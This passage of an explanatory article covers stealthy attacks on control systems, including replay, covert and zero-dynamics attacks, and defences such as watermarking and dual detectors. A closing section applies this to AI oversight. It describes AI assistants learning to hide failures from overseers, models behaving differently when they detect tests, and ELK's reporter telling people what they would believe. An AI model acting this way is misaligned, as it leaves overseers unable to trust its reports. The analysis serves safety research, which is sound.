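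The evidence stays bounded because the amounts added at each step form a decreasing geometric series. Suppose the attack shifts the first residual by a tenth of its normal spread, and the shift then shrinks by 10% per step. The first step adds 0.005 to the divergence, and the total over all steps is 0.026. No detector can raise its detection probability more than 16 percentage points above its false-alarm probability, however long it runs. If the initial shift is a tenth as large, the limit falls to 1.6 points and the same damage takes longer to occur.

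The theorem therefore allows arbitrarily large deviations at an arbitrarily small $\epsilon$. Khazraei and Pajic contrast this with the 2017 bound, under which more harm requires a larger $\epsilon$. But the two results differ in more than their definitions of stealth. The 2017 bound is about prediction errors caused by false commands, whereas the nonlinear theorem is about plant deviations caused by false readings, and its proof requires an unstable plant.

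The attack also needs either process noise or measurement noise to stay hidden. Without either, a defender who knew the plant's history could predict every reading exactly, and even the smallest false starting state would reveal the attack.

The main theorem assumes an attacker with complete knowledge. A second version assumes an attacker who knows how the controller works but has only an estimate of the state and doesn't see the commands. This version requires stronger forms of stability and instability, and the quality of the estimate limits how stealthy the attack can be. For linear plants, the attacker needs only the matrices $A$ and $C$, and doesn't have to know the controller or the filter gain.

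### Cameras and learned perception

Many newer controllers use camera images as well as ordinary sensor readings. Most research on attacking them has looked for small changes to an image that make a neural network misread it. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* considers attackers who can change the images by any amount, as long as the sequence stays believable. If a car uses a camera to stay in its lane, the false images could show the road from slightly further left or right. The attacker may also have to falsify other sensor readings to match the images.

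The attacker shows the controller what the camera would see if the plant were in a false state. The paper assumes that a neural network extracts the state from images with an error that stays below a known bound near normal operation. An attacker who can estimate the plant's true state during the attack can come arbitrarily close to strict stealth if the estimate is accurate enough. If the attacker knows only the equations of motion, the guarantee of stealth in nonlinear plants weakens as the intended deviation grows.

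The two cases become the same when the plant is linear. If the controller is also linear, the attacker's guarantee of stealth depends on how accurately the network reads images. Large errors may remove that guarantee, but they also lead to poor control when nobody is attacking, so making perception worse is not a useful defence.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning balanced a simulated pendulum upright, using images and the measured angular velocity. A separate network, trained on 500 images, read the angle for the anomaly detector, which applied a chi-square test to the residuals of a Kalman filter adapted to nonlinear plants. In the attack, the false state began 0.001 away from the true one in each of the two state variables, and the pendulum swung into the unsafe range. The residual stayed at its normal level when the attack used a sufficiently accurate estimate of the state,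 and also in the attack that used no estimate. Less accurate estimates left a larger residual.

The simulation used only one detector, so the claim about all detectors depends on the proof. The proof shows that suitable images exist, but not that an attacker could produce them convincingly in real time. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that doesn't meet them may still be vulnerable.

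*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) applies the same measure to learned agents, such as programs trained by reinforcement learning to choose actions from observations. An *ε-illusory* attack lowers the agent's reward as far as possible while keeping the divergence over the whole sequence of observations and actions below $\epsilon$. The paper takes the divergence in the opposite direction, from the normal distribution to the attacked one. The two directions generally give different values, but each is zero exactly when the other is.

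The paper's simplest example has one decision. The world starts in state 1 with probability one third and in state 2 with probability two thirds, and the agent must choose an action that suits the state. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the expected reward from 1 to 0, but the agent then observes state 1 two thirds of the time, so over many rounds it could notice the change. A subtler attacker always lies in state 1 and lies half the time in state 2. The agent then observes each state exactly as often as it would without an attack, so no statistical test on its observations can reveal the attack. The expected reward is one sixth rather than 0, so this attack does less damage than constant lying.

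Franzmeyer and colleagues found that, on standard reinforcement-learning tasks, their attacks worked against agents equipped with the best available detectors, which caught earlier kinds of attack. A small study suggested that people also found the new attacks harder to spot than the earlier ones, apparently because the false observations still seemed to obey the laws of motion. The researchers concluded that software defences may not be enough without protection for the hardware and the wider system.

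### What the attacker has to know

Most of these theorems assume that the attacker knows the plant's equations exactly, which limits how well they predict real attacks. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (2026) raises this objection for cars. The model-based work shows that stealthy attacks are possible in theory, but provides little evidence about what outsiders without privileged knowledge could do. Earlier work that uses machine learning to generate attacks was tested mainly against detectors that check an estimator's residual, not against intrusion detection systems that monitor traffic on a car's internal network.

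*Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) also requires stealth against any detector, but assumes the attacker has no access to the drone's model, its controller or the way it combines sensor readings. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) still assumes a known linear system but works in continuous time. It characterises the best attacks both for attackers who fix their signal in advance and for those who adapt it during the attack.

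Defenders have used the theory less. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) observes that most detectors treat false data as an ordinary anomaly and ignore an attacker's effort to stay hidden. It uses the divergence to design a detector for attacks that add a bias to a noisy linear system.

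## What exposes hidden attacks

The limits in the previous sections apply when the plant, its sensors and its communication lines are fixed, but a defender can change all of them. Some changes make it harder for an attacker to predict what the readings should look like. Others remove the hidden motion, make it fade, or let the defender check the data at a point the attacker cannot reach. All of these changes reduce performance or require more equipment, and most work only if the attacker lacks certain knowledge or access.

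### Replay and covert attacks

In a *replay attack*, the attacker records sensor readings while the plant runs normally and later sends the recording to the controller in place of the real readings. The attacker doesn't need a model of the plant. A healthy plant that holds a constant level produces much the same readings at any time, so old readings look as plausible as new ones. The replay also breaks the feedback loop, because the controller responds to the recording instead of the plant's actual state.

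Teixeira and colleagues staged a replay attack on their four-tank rig to simulate the theft of water from tank 4, an upper tank that drains into tank 2. About 90 seconds into the run, the attack began to replay old data from the gauge on tank 2. Ten seconds later, the simulated thief opened a tap on tank 4 and left it open for about 80 seconds, which emptied the tank. The replay continued for another 100 seconds, until the levels were back to normal, because real readings before then would have revealed the theft. The residual stayed below the alarm threshold throughout.

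The thief falsified only one of the rig's two gauges, and so had to know which one to falsify. Water missing from tank 4 lowers tank 2 but not tank 1, so the gauge on tank 1 could keep sending genuine readings. Teixeira and colleagues point out that such a theft has to be a zero-dynamics attack with respect to the genuine gauges. An attacker who replays old readings from every gauge doesn't need to know how the tanks are connected.

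In a *covert attack*, the attacker alters the commands, uses a model to calculate how this changes the readings, and subtracts that change before the readings reach the controller. On the single tank, an attacker could add enough inflow to raise the level by 1 millimetre a second and subtract 1 millimetre more from the gauge reading every second. After five minutes the level would be 300 millimetres too high, but the reading would still be normal. If $G$ is the plant's response to commands, the false signals added to the commands ($b^u$) and to the readings ($b^y$) satisfy $b^y = -G\,b^u$. Pasqualetti and colleagues describe a covert attack as a replay attack with feedback. Unlike a replay attack, however, a covert attack leaves the real noise in the readings, along with the plant's response to the operator's own commands.

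### Watermarking

A recording contains the plant's responses to old commands, so in 2009 Mo and Sinopoli proposed detecting replayed readings by adding a *watermark*, a small random signal, to the commands. Replayed readings respond to the watermark used during the recording rather than the current one.

The filter's equations show how much this helps. Suppose the command is $u_k = -F\hat{x}_k + m_k$, where $F$ is the controller's gain and $m_k$ is the watermark. Let a prime mark the values at the time of the recording, and let $d_k = \hat{x}_k - \hat{x}'_k$ be the difference between the present estimate and the old one. Both estimates use the same readings, so the readings cancel:

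$$d_{k+1} = (A - BF - LC)\,d_k + B\,(m_k - m'_k), \qquad r_k = r'_k - C\,d_k.$$

Without a watermark, the second term of the first equation is zero. If the matrix in the first term makes $d_k$ shrink, the residual soon matches the one from the time of the recording, when nothing was wrong. If the matrix makes $d_k$ grow, that growth exposes the replay.

If the controller on the single tank removes half of the estimated deviation each second, then $F = \tfrac12$. The factor in front of $d_k$ is $1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = 0$, so without a watermark a replay becomes invisible after one second. A watermark with variance $q$ raises the variance of the residual during a replay from 4 to $4 + 2q$. It also raises the variance of the water level by $\tfrac43 q$, even when there is no attack, because the pump keeps making random adjustments.

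| Typical watermark (mm per second) | Typical level deviation, no attack (mm) | Typical pump adjustment, no attack (mm per second) | Chi-square alarm rate during a replay | Time for a test that uses the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1% | never detects it |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.5% | 7 minutes |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 3.5% | 100 seconds |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 14% | 21 seconds |

The last column is for a detector that compares each residual with the watermark the defender has just added. It gives the time until the false-alarm probability falls to about one in a million. These times are again only a rough guide.

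A watermark of 1 millimetre a second barely helps the ordinary chi-square detector, which does not use the defender's known sequence of random numbers. The detector that uses this sequence gains about three times as much evidence per second. The same watermark makes the level slightly less steady and more than doubles the pump's typical adjustment, and it does so all the time, even if no attack ever occurs.

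The defence assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt the recording to the current commands. An attacker who can read the commands live and has a model of the plant can calculate the effect of each new watermark and correct the recording. But this loses the main attraction of a replay attack, which is that it requires no model.

### Why a test signal does not expose every attack

Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that active monitors, which inject test signals, do no better than passive ones against undetectable attacks. A watermark is a test signal, so the theorem applies to detectors that use one. In a linear plant, a test signal adds the same amount to the readings with and without an attack, as the operator's ordinary commands do, so it cancels out when the two are compared. The attacker doesn't need to know the test signal, or even that there is one.

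Watermarking's success against replay attacks is consistent with the theorem, because a replay attack deletes the genuine readings, and the plant's response to the watermark disappears with them. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* therefore classes replay as a *multiplicative* attack, one whose false signal depends on the plant's own data. A covert attack subtracts only the effect of the attacker's own interference, so the response to the watermark remains in the readings. A zero-dynamics attack doesn't tamper with the readings. Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude that replay is not a worst-case attack.

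Watermarking is useful against attackers who have no model of the plant. It doesn't help against a covert attacker who works out the false signals in advance, even if the attacker's model is slightly wrong. In a linear plant, the model's error changes the residual by the same amount with or without a watermark.

### Added sensors and altered structure

Against an attacker with an exact model, the defender can change the plant or the set of quantities the sensors measure. In *Revealing stealthy attacks in control systems*, Teixeira and colleagues gave necessary and sufficient conditions for such a change to reveal a zero-dynamics attack. The principle follows from the equations for hidden motion. An attack prepared in advance has a fixed growth factor $\nu$ and a fixed input direction $g$. If the change turns the plant's matrices into $\tilde{A}$, $\tilde{B}$ and $\tilde{C}$, the old attack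 can remain hidden only if some state $x$ satisfies

$$(\nu I - \tilde{A})\,x = \tilde{B} g, \qquad \tilde{C} x = 0.$$

In the plant with two joined tanks, the attacker hides a surplus of 100 millimetres in the tank without a gauge by slowing the pump enough to remove 10 millimetres from the gauged tank in one step. If the operator widens the pipe so that a fifth of the difference in level flows through at each step instead of a tenth, the surplus adds 20 millimetres to the gauged tank. The attacker still removes only 10, so the gauge rises by 10 millimetres and reveals the attack.

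But an attacker who finds out about the wider pipe can redo the calculation, because the plant still has a zero, now at 0.8 instead of 0.9. To stop an informed attacker, the change has to remove the hidden motion or make it fade. On the four-tank rig, the owner could turn the valves so that the pumps' shares to the lower tanks add up to more than 100%, which makes the zero stable. This needs no extra equipment, but it limits how the pumps can divide their water, and a real plant may need a different division. A gauge on the hidden tank removes the hidden motion altogether, as long as the attacker can't falsify that gauge's readings too.

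Adding sensors doesn't expose an attack if they are in the wrong place. Teixeira and colleagues describe a *local* zero-dynamics attack, in which the attacker needs to know only one part of the plant. The attack stays hidden if it changes neither the sensor readings in that part nor anything that part passes on to the rest of the plant. With the two pumped upper tanks that drain into one lower tank, a gauge on either upper tank would reveal the attack, but gauges on every downstream tank would not. Keeping the downstream equations secret wouldn't prevent the attack either, because the attacker doesn't use them.

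### Modified holds and samplers

Digital control can create unstable zeros that the physical plant lacks, but it also lets engineers move them to stable locations. Shim and colleagues do this by replacing the usual *zero-order hold*, which keeps each command constant until the next one arrives, with a *generalized hold*, which varies the command within each interval according to a fixed pattern.

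Suppose, for example, that a sensor reads the position of a 1-kilogram cart once a second, and a controller sets the force on the cart. If the cart is at its proper position but moving at velocity $v$, a constant force of $-2v$ brings it back to the same position one second later, now moving at $-v$. An attacker can repeat this with alternating signs, so the cart swings back and forth while every reading is normal. The sampled plant has a zero at $-1$, so the swing never dies out.

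Suppose the hold applies 1.5 times the commanded force in the first half of each second and 0.5 times in the second half. The average force is the same, but force applied early has more time to move the cart. A command of $-1.6v$ now brings the cart back to its starting position by the end of the second, when its speed is $-0.6v$. The zero has moved to $-0.6$, so the hidden swing loses 40% of its speed every second. The attack still doesn't show in the readings, but it can no longer build up.

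Shim and colleagues prove that a pattern with as many pieces as the plant has state variables can place all the zeros of the sampled plant anywhere the designer wants, including unstable zeros that the plant had before sampling. The theorem covers plants with one input and one output, for almost all sampling intervals, if the commands can steer every state variable and every state variable can be determined from the readings. Shim and colleagues look for the pattern closest to a constant command among those that make all the zeros stable.

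The uneven commands disturb the plant between readings. They also change how the sampled plant behaves, so engineers have to redesign the controller. Shim and colleagues leave open how well a chosen pattern works when the plant differs from its model.

A *generalized sampler* avoids the disturbance between readings because it leaves the commands alone. It combines several readings from each interval into a weighted sum, with weights that make the zeros stable. The control room receives this sum instead of the latest reading, which makes the plant harder to monitor. Both methods assume that the attacker alters numbers on the network; an attacker who has taken over the hold itself can ignore its pattern.

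The defender can also send every reading from the interval to the controller instead of combining them. Shim and colleagues mention earlier work that uses this kind of *multirate* sampling to detect attacks. On the cart with the ordinary hold, two position readings per command eliminate the hidden motion. A force of $-2v$ keeps the end-of-second reading normal, but the half-second reading would need a force of $-4v$, and the attacker can't apply both in one command. On the simulated X-38 spacecraft, by contrast, the actuators updated faster than the sensors.

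Multirate sampling requires faster sensors and more network capacity, and the detector must still allow for noise. With a force of $-2v$, the cart is off its position by $v/4$ at the half-second, so a slow enough swing could still pass as measurement error. Faster readings also don't help against a pole-dynamics attack, in which the attacker falsifies the readings.

### Switching and encoding

The operator can keep changing the plant, for example by switching between layouts, so that the attacker never knows which motion is hidden. This is an alternative to removing every hidden motion. Suppose a plant's three identical tanks are arranged as two upper tanks feeding a lower tank with a gauge, and each upper tank passes a tenth of its deviation down every second. An attacker has raised the level in the left upper tank by 100 millimetres and lowered the level in the right one by 100, so their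 effects on the lower tank cancel.

If the operator opens the left drain so that it passes a fifth, the left tank adds 20 millimetres to the lower level and the right tank takes away 10, so the gauge rises by 10 millimetres one second later. An attacker who learns of the switch only when it happens can't prevent this, because any change to the pumps must pass through the upper tanks first. But one who knew the time in advance could lower the right tank to 200 millimetres below normal just before the switch, if the pump allowed it, and the effects would cancel again.

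Switching between layouts therefore works only if the attacker cannot predict when it happens. It also requires extra valves, and every switch disturbs the process. The detector needs an accurate model of each layout, or the switches will set off false alarms.

The operator can also encode the signals without changing the plant. *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication* (Eslami and Khorasani, 2025) describes an earlier method that uses a secret *modulation matrix* against zero-dynamics and covert attacks. The operator changes the matrix periodically so that the attacker can't work it out from the data.

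Coding the commands with secret factors can expose an attack on the three-tank plant. The controller could halve each command to the first pump and double each command to the second, and a device at the plant would reverse this. An attacker who doesn't know the factors adds 10 to the first command and subtracts 10 from the second, expecting the changes to cancel. The device turns them into an addition of 20 and a subtraction of 5, so more water reaches the lower tank and the gauge rises.

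With only one pump, a constant secret factor would not expose a zero-dynamics attack, because it would only make the hidden motion larger or smaller, and the motion would stay hidden at any size. The factor would expose a covert attack, because the attacker would subtract the wrong amount from the readings. Encoding has little effect on control performance, but both ends have to change their factors at the same moment, and an attacker who obtains the factors can compensate for them.

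### An auxiliary system at the plant

A zero-dynamics attack leaves the plant's readings normal but changes the commands that reach the actuators. Engineers can expose this change by adding an *auxiliary system* beside the plant that receives the same commands as the actuators and is designed to have no zero dynamics. It could be a small program that keeps a running total of the commands it receives, giving older ones gradually less weight, and reports the total to the control centre. The control centre calculates the same total from the commands it sent, and the two totals differ if someone altered the commands on the way.

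Eslami and Khorasani note that an earlier design of this kind assumed the attacker could not tamper with the auxiliary system's reports. An attacker who can tamper with them and knows the auxiliary system's equations can carry out a covert attack on it by calculating how the false commands change the total and subtracting that change from each report. Their own detector accounts for this attacker by also checking when the reports arrive.

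After each report, the auxiliary system calculates how long to wait before the next one:

$$t_{j+1} - t_j = \frac{s_j}{\lVert A_z\rVert\,(s_j + \lVert y_z\rVert) + \lVert C_z B_z\rVert\,\lVert u^*\rVert}, \qquad s_j = \frac{\lVert y_z\rVert + \sqrt{2\varepsilon_2}}{\sqrt{4 + 4\delta^2}}.$$

Here $y_z$ is the output of the auxiliary system, $A_z$, $B_z$ and $C_z$ are its matrices, and $u^*$ is the command that arrived. The designer chooses the constants $\delta$ and $\varepsilon_2$. The control centre makes the same calculation with the command it sent. If the two commands differ, the report arrives at the wrong time, which the attacker cannot correct even though they can correct the number in the report.

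With the constants from one of Eslami and Khorasani's simulations, and with $y_z$ and the command both of size 1, the interval is 12.5 milliseconds. An attacker who adds 10% to the command shortens the interval by about 0.6 milliseconds. Eslami and Khorasani suggest a tolerance equal to the network delay, which is at most 0.2 milliseconds in their example, a CAN bus, so the shorter interval would raise an alarm.

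The interval depends only on the sizes of the signals, so a false command that was divided differently among several actuators but kept the same overall size might pass at first. Eslami and Khorasani argue that a zero-dynamics attack can't keep passing this way, because the plant's equations determine the attack signal's form.

They simulated a four-tank process and how an aircraft's speed responds to its throttle. The hidden motion grew by about 1.3% a second in the tanks and about 6% a second in the aircraft. When the attacker knew the auxiliary system and corrected its reports, the ordinary residual stayed below its threshold in both cases, but the timing check exposed the attack.

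The timing check assumes that an attacker can add a false signal to a transmission but can't hold it back or send one early. An attacker who controlled message timing could restore the expected schedule. Eslami and Khorasani leave attacks that both falsify and block data to later work. They suggest a statistical test of arrival times for networks whose delays vary.

### Checking commands at the plant

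*Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats zero-dynamics, covert and replay attacks as a single class called *kernel attacks*. In each case, the commands the controller sent and the readings it received fit the plant's equations, exactly for zero-dynamics and covert attacks and approximately for a replay during steady operation. A detector beside the controller receives only these commands and readings, so a better filter or a stricter threshold does not help.

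They therefore add a second detector at the plant, where the genuine readings are available, and give it a copy of the controller's equations. It calculates the command the controller should have sent in response to those readings and compares it with the command that arrived. In the covert attack on the single tank, the real level after five minutes is 300 millimetres too high. A controller responding to that level would cut the inflow sharply, but the command that arrives still adds water.

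The two detectors together leave no room for an attack that adds false signals to the data. Let $G$ again be the plant's response to commands and $K$ the controller's response to readings. To pass the check at the controller, the attacker has to cancel the effect of the false commands on the readings, so $b^y = -G\,b^u$. To pass the check at the plant, the attacker has to cancel the controller's reaction to the false readings, so $b^u = -K\,b^y$. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

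$$b^y = G K\, b^y.$$

In a properly designed feedback loop, the only solution is $b^y = 0$, which makes $b^u$ zero too. Xue and colleagues prove this for linear systems in general. The calculation assumes that the deviations start at zero, but if the attacker can also exploit a false starting state, the false signals must follow the loop's free motion, which dies out in a stable loop.

The second detector also helps tell attacks from equipment faults. If a tank leaks, its readings no longer fit the plant's equations, but the controller reacts correctly to the readings it receives, so only the detector beside the controller raises an alarm. When Xue and colleagues tested this on a simulated unmanned aircraft, a fault set off only the detector beside the controller, a covert attack set off only the one at the plant, and both together set off both. A replay attack also set off the detector at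 the plant, but the old readings it fed the controller hid a fault that occurred at the same time.

The method needs no watermark, secret code or extra channel for sending commands back. But the detector at the plant must receive genuine readings, so it can't expose an attacker who has tampered with the gauge. It also needs the controller's current target. Equipment at the plant usually doesn't receive this, so Xue and colleagues consider only targets that are zero or follow a fixed pattern. Their proof covers attacks that leave both residuals exactly unchanged, but both detectors must tolerate some noise, which leaves room for small attacks.

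Xue and colleagues also adjusted the controller to make attacks more visible at the plant, and detection improved considerably in two simulated systems. In theory, another part of the controller can compensate so that control performance doesn't suffer. However, they report only how the detectors responded in the simulations, not how well the adjusted controllers ran the systems.

*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* develops a more general theory with a similar conclusion. It treats false commands and false readings as equivalent to a single unknown signal added to the command, and shows that faults affect a different part of the data. The *input residual*, the difference between the actual command and the expected one, therefore reveals attacks better than the usual residual, which compares readings.

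The paper also proposes dividing the controller between two sites. The part that keeps the plant stable runs at the plant and sends the control centre its residual instead of the readings. The plant then stays stable even if communication fails, and an eavesdropper learns less about it. However, the owner has to install and protect more computing equipment at the plant.

*Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* checks the commands sent to nonlinear plants with several inputs and outputs. It simulates a controller that makes a model of the plant follow the measured output, then compares that controller's command with the one that reaches the plant. When the difference reveals an attack, a neural network estimates the false part of the command and subtracts it. The network learns during operation, so it doesn't need examples of earlier attacks. The method worked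 in simulations of a four-tank system.

According to the paper, the difference converges to zero without an attack even if the model is inexact, provided the control loop is stable enough, but this is doubtful. If a pump delivers 10% less than the model assumes, the real controller has to command more than the simulated one, and the difference persists. The proof bounds the model's error by a quantity that is zero when the model's state matches the plant's, but an inexact model can be wrong even then. The alarm threshold would have to allow for this error, and an attacker could hide a false command of the same size.

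## Does the same limit apply to those who oversee AI systems?

An overseer, the person or model that judges whether an AI system's output is acceptable, does a job much like an anomaly detector's. The overseer reads an answer, a piece of code or a report, compares it with what good work usually looks like, and accepts it if nothing seems wrong. The argument that overseers face a similar limit has four premises:

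1. An overseer accepts output that fits what they expect and can observe.
2. Different underlying situations can produce the same observations.
3. The AI system, or the training that shapes it, can find that gap.
4. What lies in the gap can be harmful.

The terms of the two fields correspond roughly as follows.

| Control system | Oversight of an AI system |
|---|---|
| State of the plant | The true situation, such as whether the code works or what the system did |
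| Measurement | Visible output, such as an answer, a log or written reasoning |
| Model of the plant | The overseer's expectations |
| Alarm threshold | How much oddness the overseer lets pass to avoid false alarms |
| Zero dynamics | Changes to the true situation that alter nothing the overseer sees |

Published work supports the first three rows. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) includes limits on observability, the ability to infer a system's state from its inputs and outputs, among the limits that matter for controlling AI. It traces these limits to several states producing the same output. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a safety engineering method and treats the overseer as a controller whose "process model" of the AI may be wrong, for example because the AI behaved well only during testing. Perrier's *Out of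 Control* (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment research. The last two rows are only an analogy, because an overseer does not calculate a residual or set a numerical threshold.

### What the overseer can see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, gave the first premise a mathematical form. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people compare outputs, a program learns a score from their choices, and training pushes the AI system toward higher scores. If people see only part of what happened, the score that the program learns for a course of events $s$ is, apart from a constant,

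$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s').$$

Here $O(s)$ is what the overseer sees when $s$ happens, $B(s' \mid O(s))$ is the probability they then assign to $s'$ having happened, and $G(s')$ is how good $s'$ really is. Training therefore rewards whatever looks good to an overseer who sees only $O(s)$.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages, while the overseer reads only the log. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 6, a failure that shows in the log $-4$, a hidden failure $-5$ and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. Honest attempts are then worth 1 on average, and attempts that hide any error are worth 0.5. But a hidden failure leaves an empty log, which could also mean that the assistant never tried. An overseer who thinks an empty log conceals a failure with probability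 $p$ values it at $-5p$, so hiding errors appears to be worth $3 - 2.5p$, which is more than honesty's 1 whenever $p$ is below 0.8. Even an overseer who suspects that 70% of empty logs conceal a failure would therefore train the assistant to hide its errors.

Making overseers more suspicious has a drawback, just as lowering an alarm threshold does. In a second example, a successful installation adds nothing to the log, but the assistant can choose to print a long report that the overseer would rather not read. If the overseer is too suspicious when the log shows nothing, training favours the long report. Lang and colleagues also show that the problem disappears if the overseer knows exactly how the assistant chooses its actions and can reason perfectly about the consequences, but an overseer with that knowledge would hardly need to look at the log.

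### One output, several situations

Suppose the training program does have a correct description of what overseers believe when they see each output. Lang and colleagues prove that their feedback may still leave open what they want. A scoring $\tilde G$ fits all possible feedback exactly when

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma.$$

$\mathbf{B}$ is the table of the overseer's beliefs, $\ker \mathbf{B}$ contains the changes in score that average to zero under those beliefs, and $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ contains the scorings that add up rewards for individual states. The constant $c$ does not affect the comparisons.

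In the first installation example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If the overseer considers the two cases equally likely, scoring suppression 106 and no suppression $-94$ gives the same average as scoring both 6. No one could tell these scorings apart from the overseer's comparisons, however many there were, but a system trained on the first scoring would always suppress its error messages.

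This theorem is the closest formal parallel to the results on hidden attacks, since both describe what a linear map sends to zero. But a plant's monitor is meant to infer the plant's state, while the training program here is meant to infer the overseer's values.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks the question that is closer to a monitor's, namely what tests reveal about an AI system. Two hypotheses $\theta$ and $\theta'$ about the system's underlying goals are equivalent under a set of tests if

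$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D)$$

for every possible record $D$ of the results. The definition has nearly the same form as Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo's definition of an undetectable attack. Santos-Grueiro proves that finite tests cannot single out one hypothesis if the system's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested and the range of possible systems is wide enough. As an illustration, he fine-tuned a small language model that complied perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation, but behaved differently when the prompt conveyed the same thing implicitly.

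By itself, this theorem proves very little, because any finite set of tests is consistent with countless hypotheses about untested cases. A bridge that has carried a thousand lorries might collapse under the next one. The control theorems are more informative, because the plant's equations determine exactly which situations remain possible. Santos-Grueiro's result matters in practice because there is evidence that AI systems recognise tests, whereas there is no similar reason to think that a bridge holds up only during inspections.

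Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, seem at first to contradict the second premise. They treat a language model as a dynamical system whose state is the recent text it works from. Each new piece of text appears in the output, so a user can reconstruct the whole state once enough text has appeared. The user can't do this if the provider adds hidden instructions, because different hidden instructions can lead to the same visible text. The proof covers models without random choices. The researchers had to build it from scratch because the standard theory of observability for nonlinear systems assumes a smoothness that language models lack.

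But "state" here means text. Someone with the text and the model's weights (the numbers set in training) can recompute every calculation the model made in producing its answer, but may still be unable to interpret those calculations. The text also isn't enough to establish whether the software it describes works.

### Selection without intent

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) showed that simple learning agents can find the gap without meaning to deceive. If a faulty sensor reports a high reward in some state, an agent that maximises the reported reward may prefer that state even though the true reward there is low.

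A short calculation shows how this works with human approval. Suppose developers train each new version of a system to imitate the outputs that overseers approved from the previous one. Attempts fail 30% of the time, and the overseers reject every failure they see. In 1% of attempts, the first version hides any failure that occurs, so the overseers approve all of those attempts. Each round then multiplies the odds of hiding by $1/0.7$, whatever the system's goals. After 10 rounds the system hides its failures in 26% of attempts, and after 20 rounds in 93%.

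Real training is messier, and overseers catch some concealed failures. But if a concealed failure, when caught, is penalized no more than an open one, the system still benefits from hiding failures as long as overseers miss any of them.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version. Let $J$ be the true average value of a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its apparent value to the overseer. If the policy that looks best, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, differs from the one that is best, $\pi^*$, and neither is optimal by the other's standard, then

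$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - J(\pi_{\text{obs}}) \;>\; J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*) - J(\pi^*).$$

This follows because $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher apparent value than $\pi^*$ but a lower true value. Compared with the best policy, the trained policy therefore makes the overseer overestimate its results more, or sacrifices real performance to make the overseer underestimate them less. Lang and colleagues call the first effect *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. The theorem assumes that each situation always produces the same observation.

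A system that did have a hidden aim could use the same gap. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) describes two hypothetical AI gardeners. One has developed a mistaken idea of beauty and openly shows the owner its tulips planted in perfect hexagons. The other behaves as the owner wants during inspections and follows its own aim when nobody is checking. The owner can correct the first gardener after one visit, but sees no reason to correct the second.

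### A system that reports what people would believe

The obvious remedy is to train the AI system to answer honestly when asked what is really going on. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is difficult. In its hypothetical example, an AI operates complicated machinery to protect a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. People rate the forecasts, and the AI carries out the sequence whose forecast they would rate highest.

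Some sequences put a fake diamond on the pedestal or tamper with the camera. The forecast then shows a safe diamond, and people approve. But to forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must somehow have accounted for the tampering. Its *latent knowledge* is information like this, which affects its forecasts without appearing in them.

To get this information, developers could add a *reporter*, a part of the AI that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in cases people can't judge. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. A *direct translator* finds the relevant facts in the predictor's calculations and puts them into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person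 would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

In the simple cases, people would reach the right conclusion, so both reporters give the same answers and the training data can't be used to tell them apart. After undetectable tampering, the direct translator would report that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator would report that it is safe. Mistakes in the training data would even make training favour the simulator. If people label 1% of the cases wrongly, a perfect direct translator disagrees with 1% of the labels, while a perfect human simulator agrees with all of them.

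Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would find the human simulator or a different reporter, and they want a method that works even in the worst case. They also consider adding more cameras that watch each other. This makes tampering harder, but they fear it would fail against a sufficiently capable system, and they think it is dangerous to depend on sensors that the AI is in effect searching for ways to fool.

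### The problem in 2025 and 2026

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress or know clearly why the problem was hard. Their organisation, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, went on to look for a difference in how the predictor produces its forecasts. It normally forecasts a safe diamond because the diamond is safe, but after tampering it produces the same forecast through a different mechanism. A program that could always distinguish the two mechanisms could flag the tampering without a human label.

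The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, explains why this might be impossible. Its example is a test for prime numbers based on Fermat's little theorem. If $n$ is prime, then $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$, for every whole number $a$. A few composite numbers, such as $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$, also pass for every $a$, but for a different reason. Someone who had only this test could ask an AI for a large prime with some rare property and receive one of these composite numbers instead.

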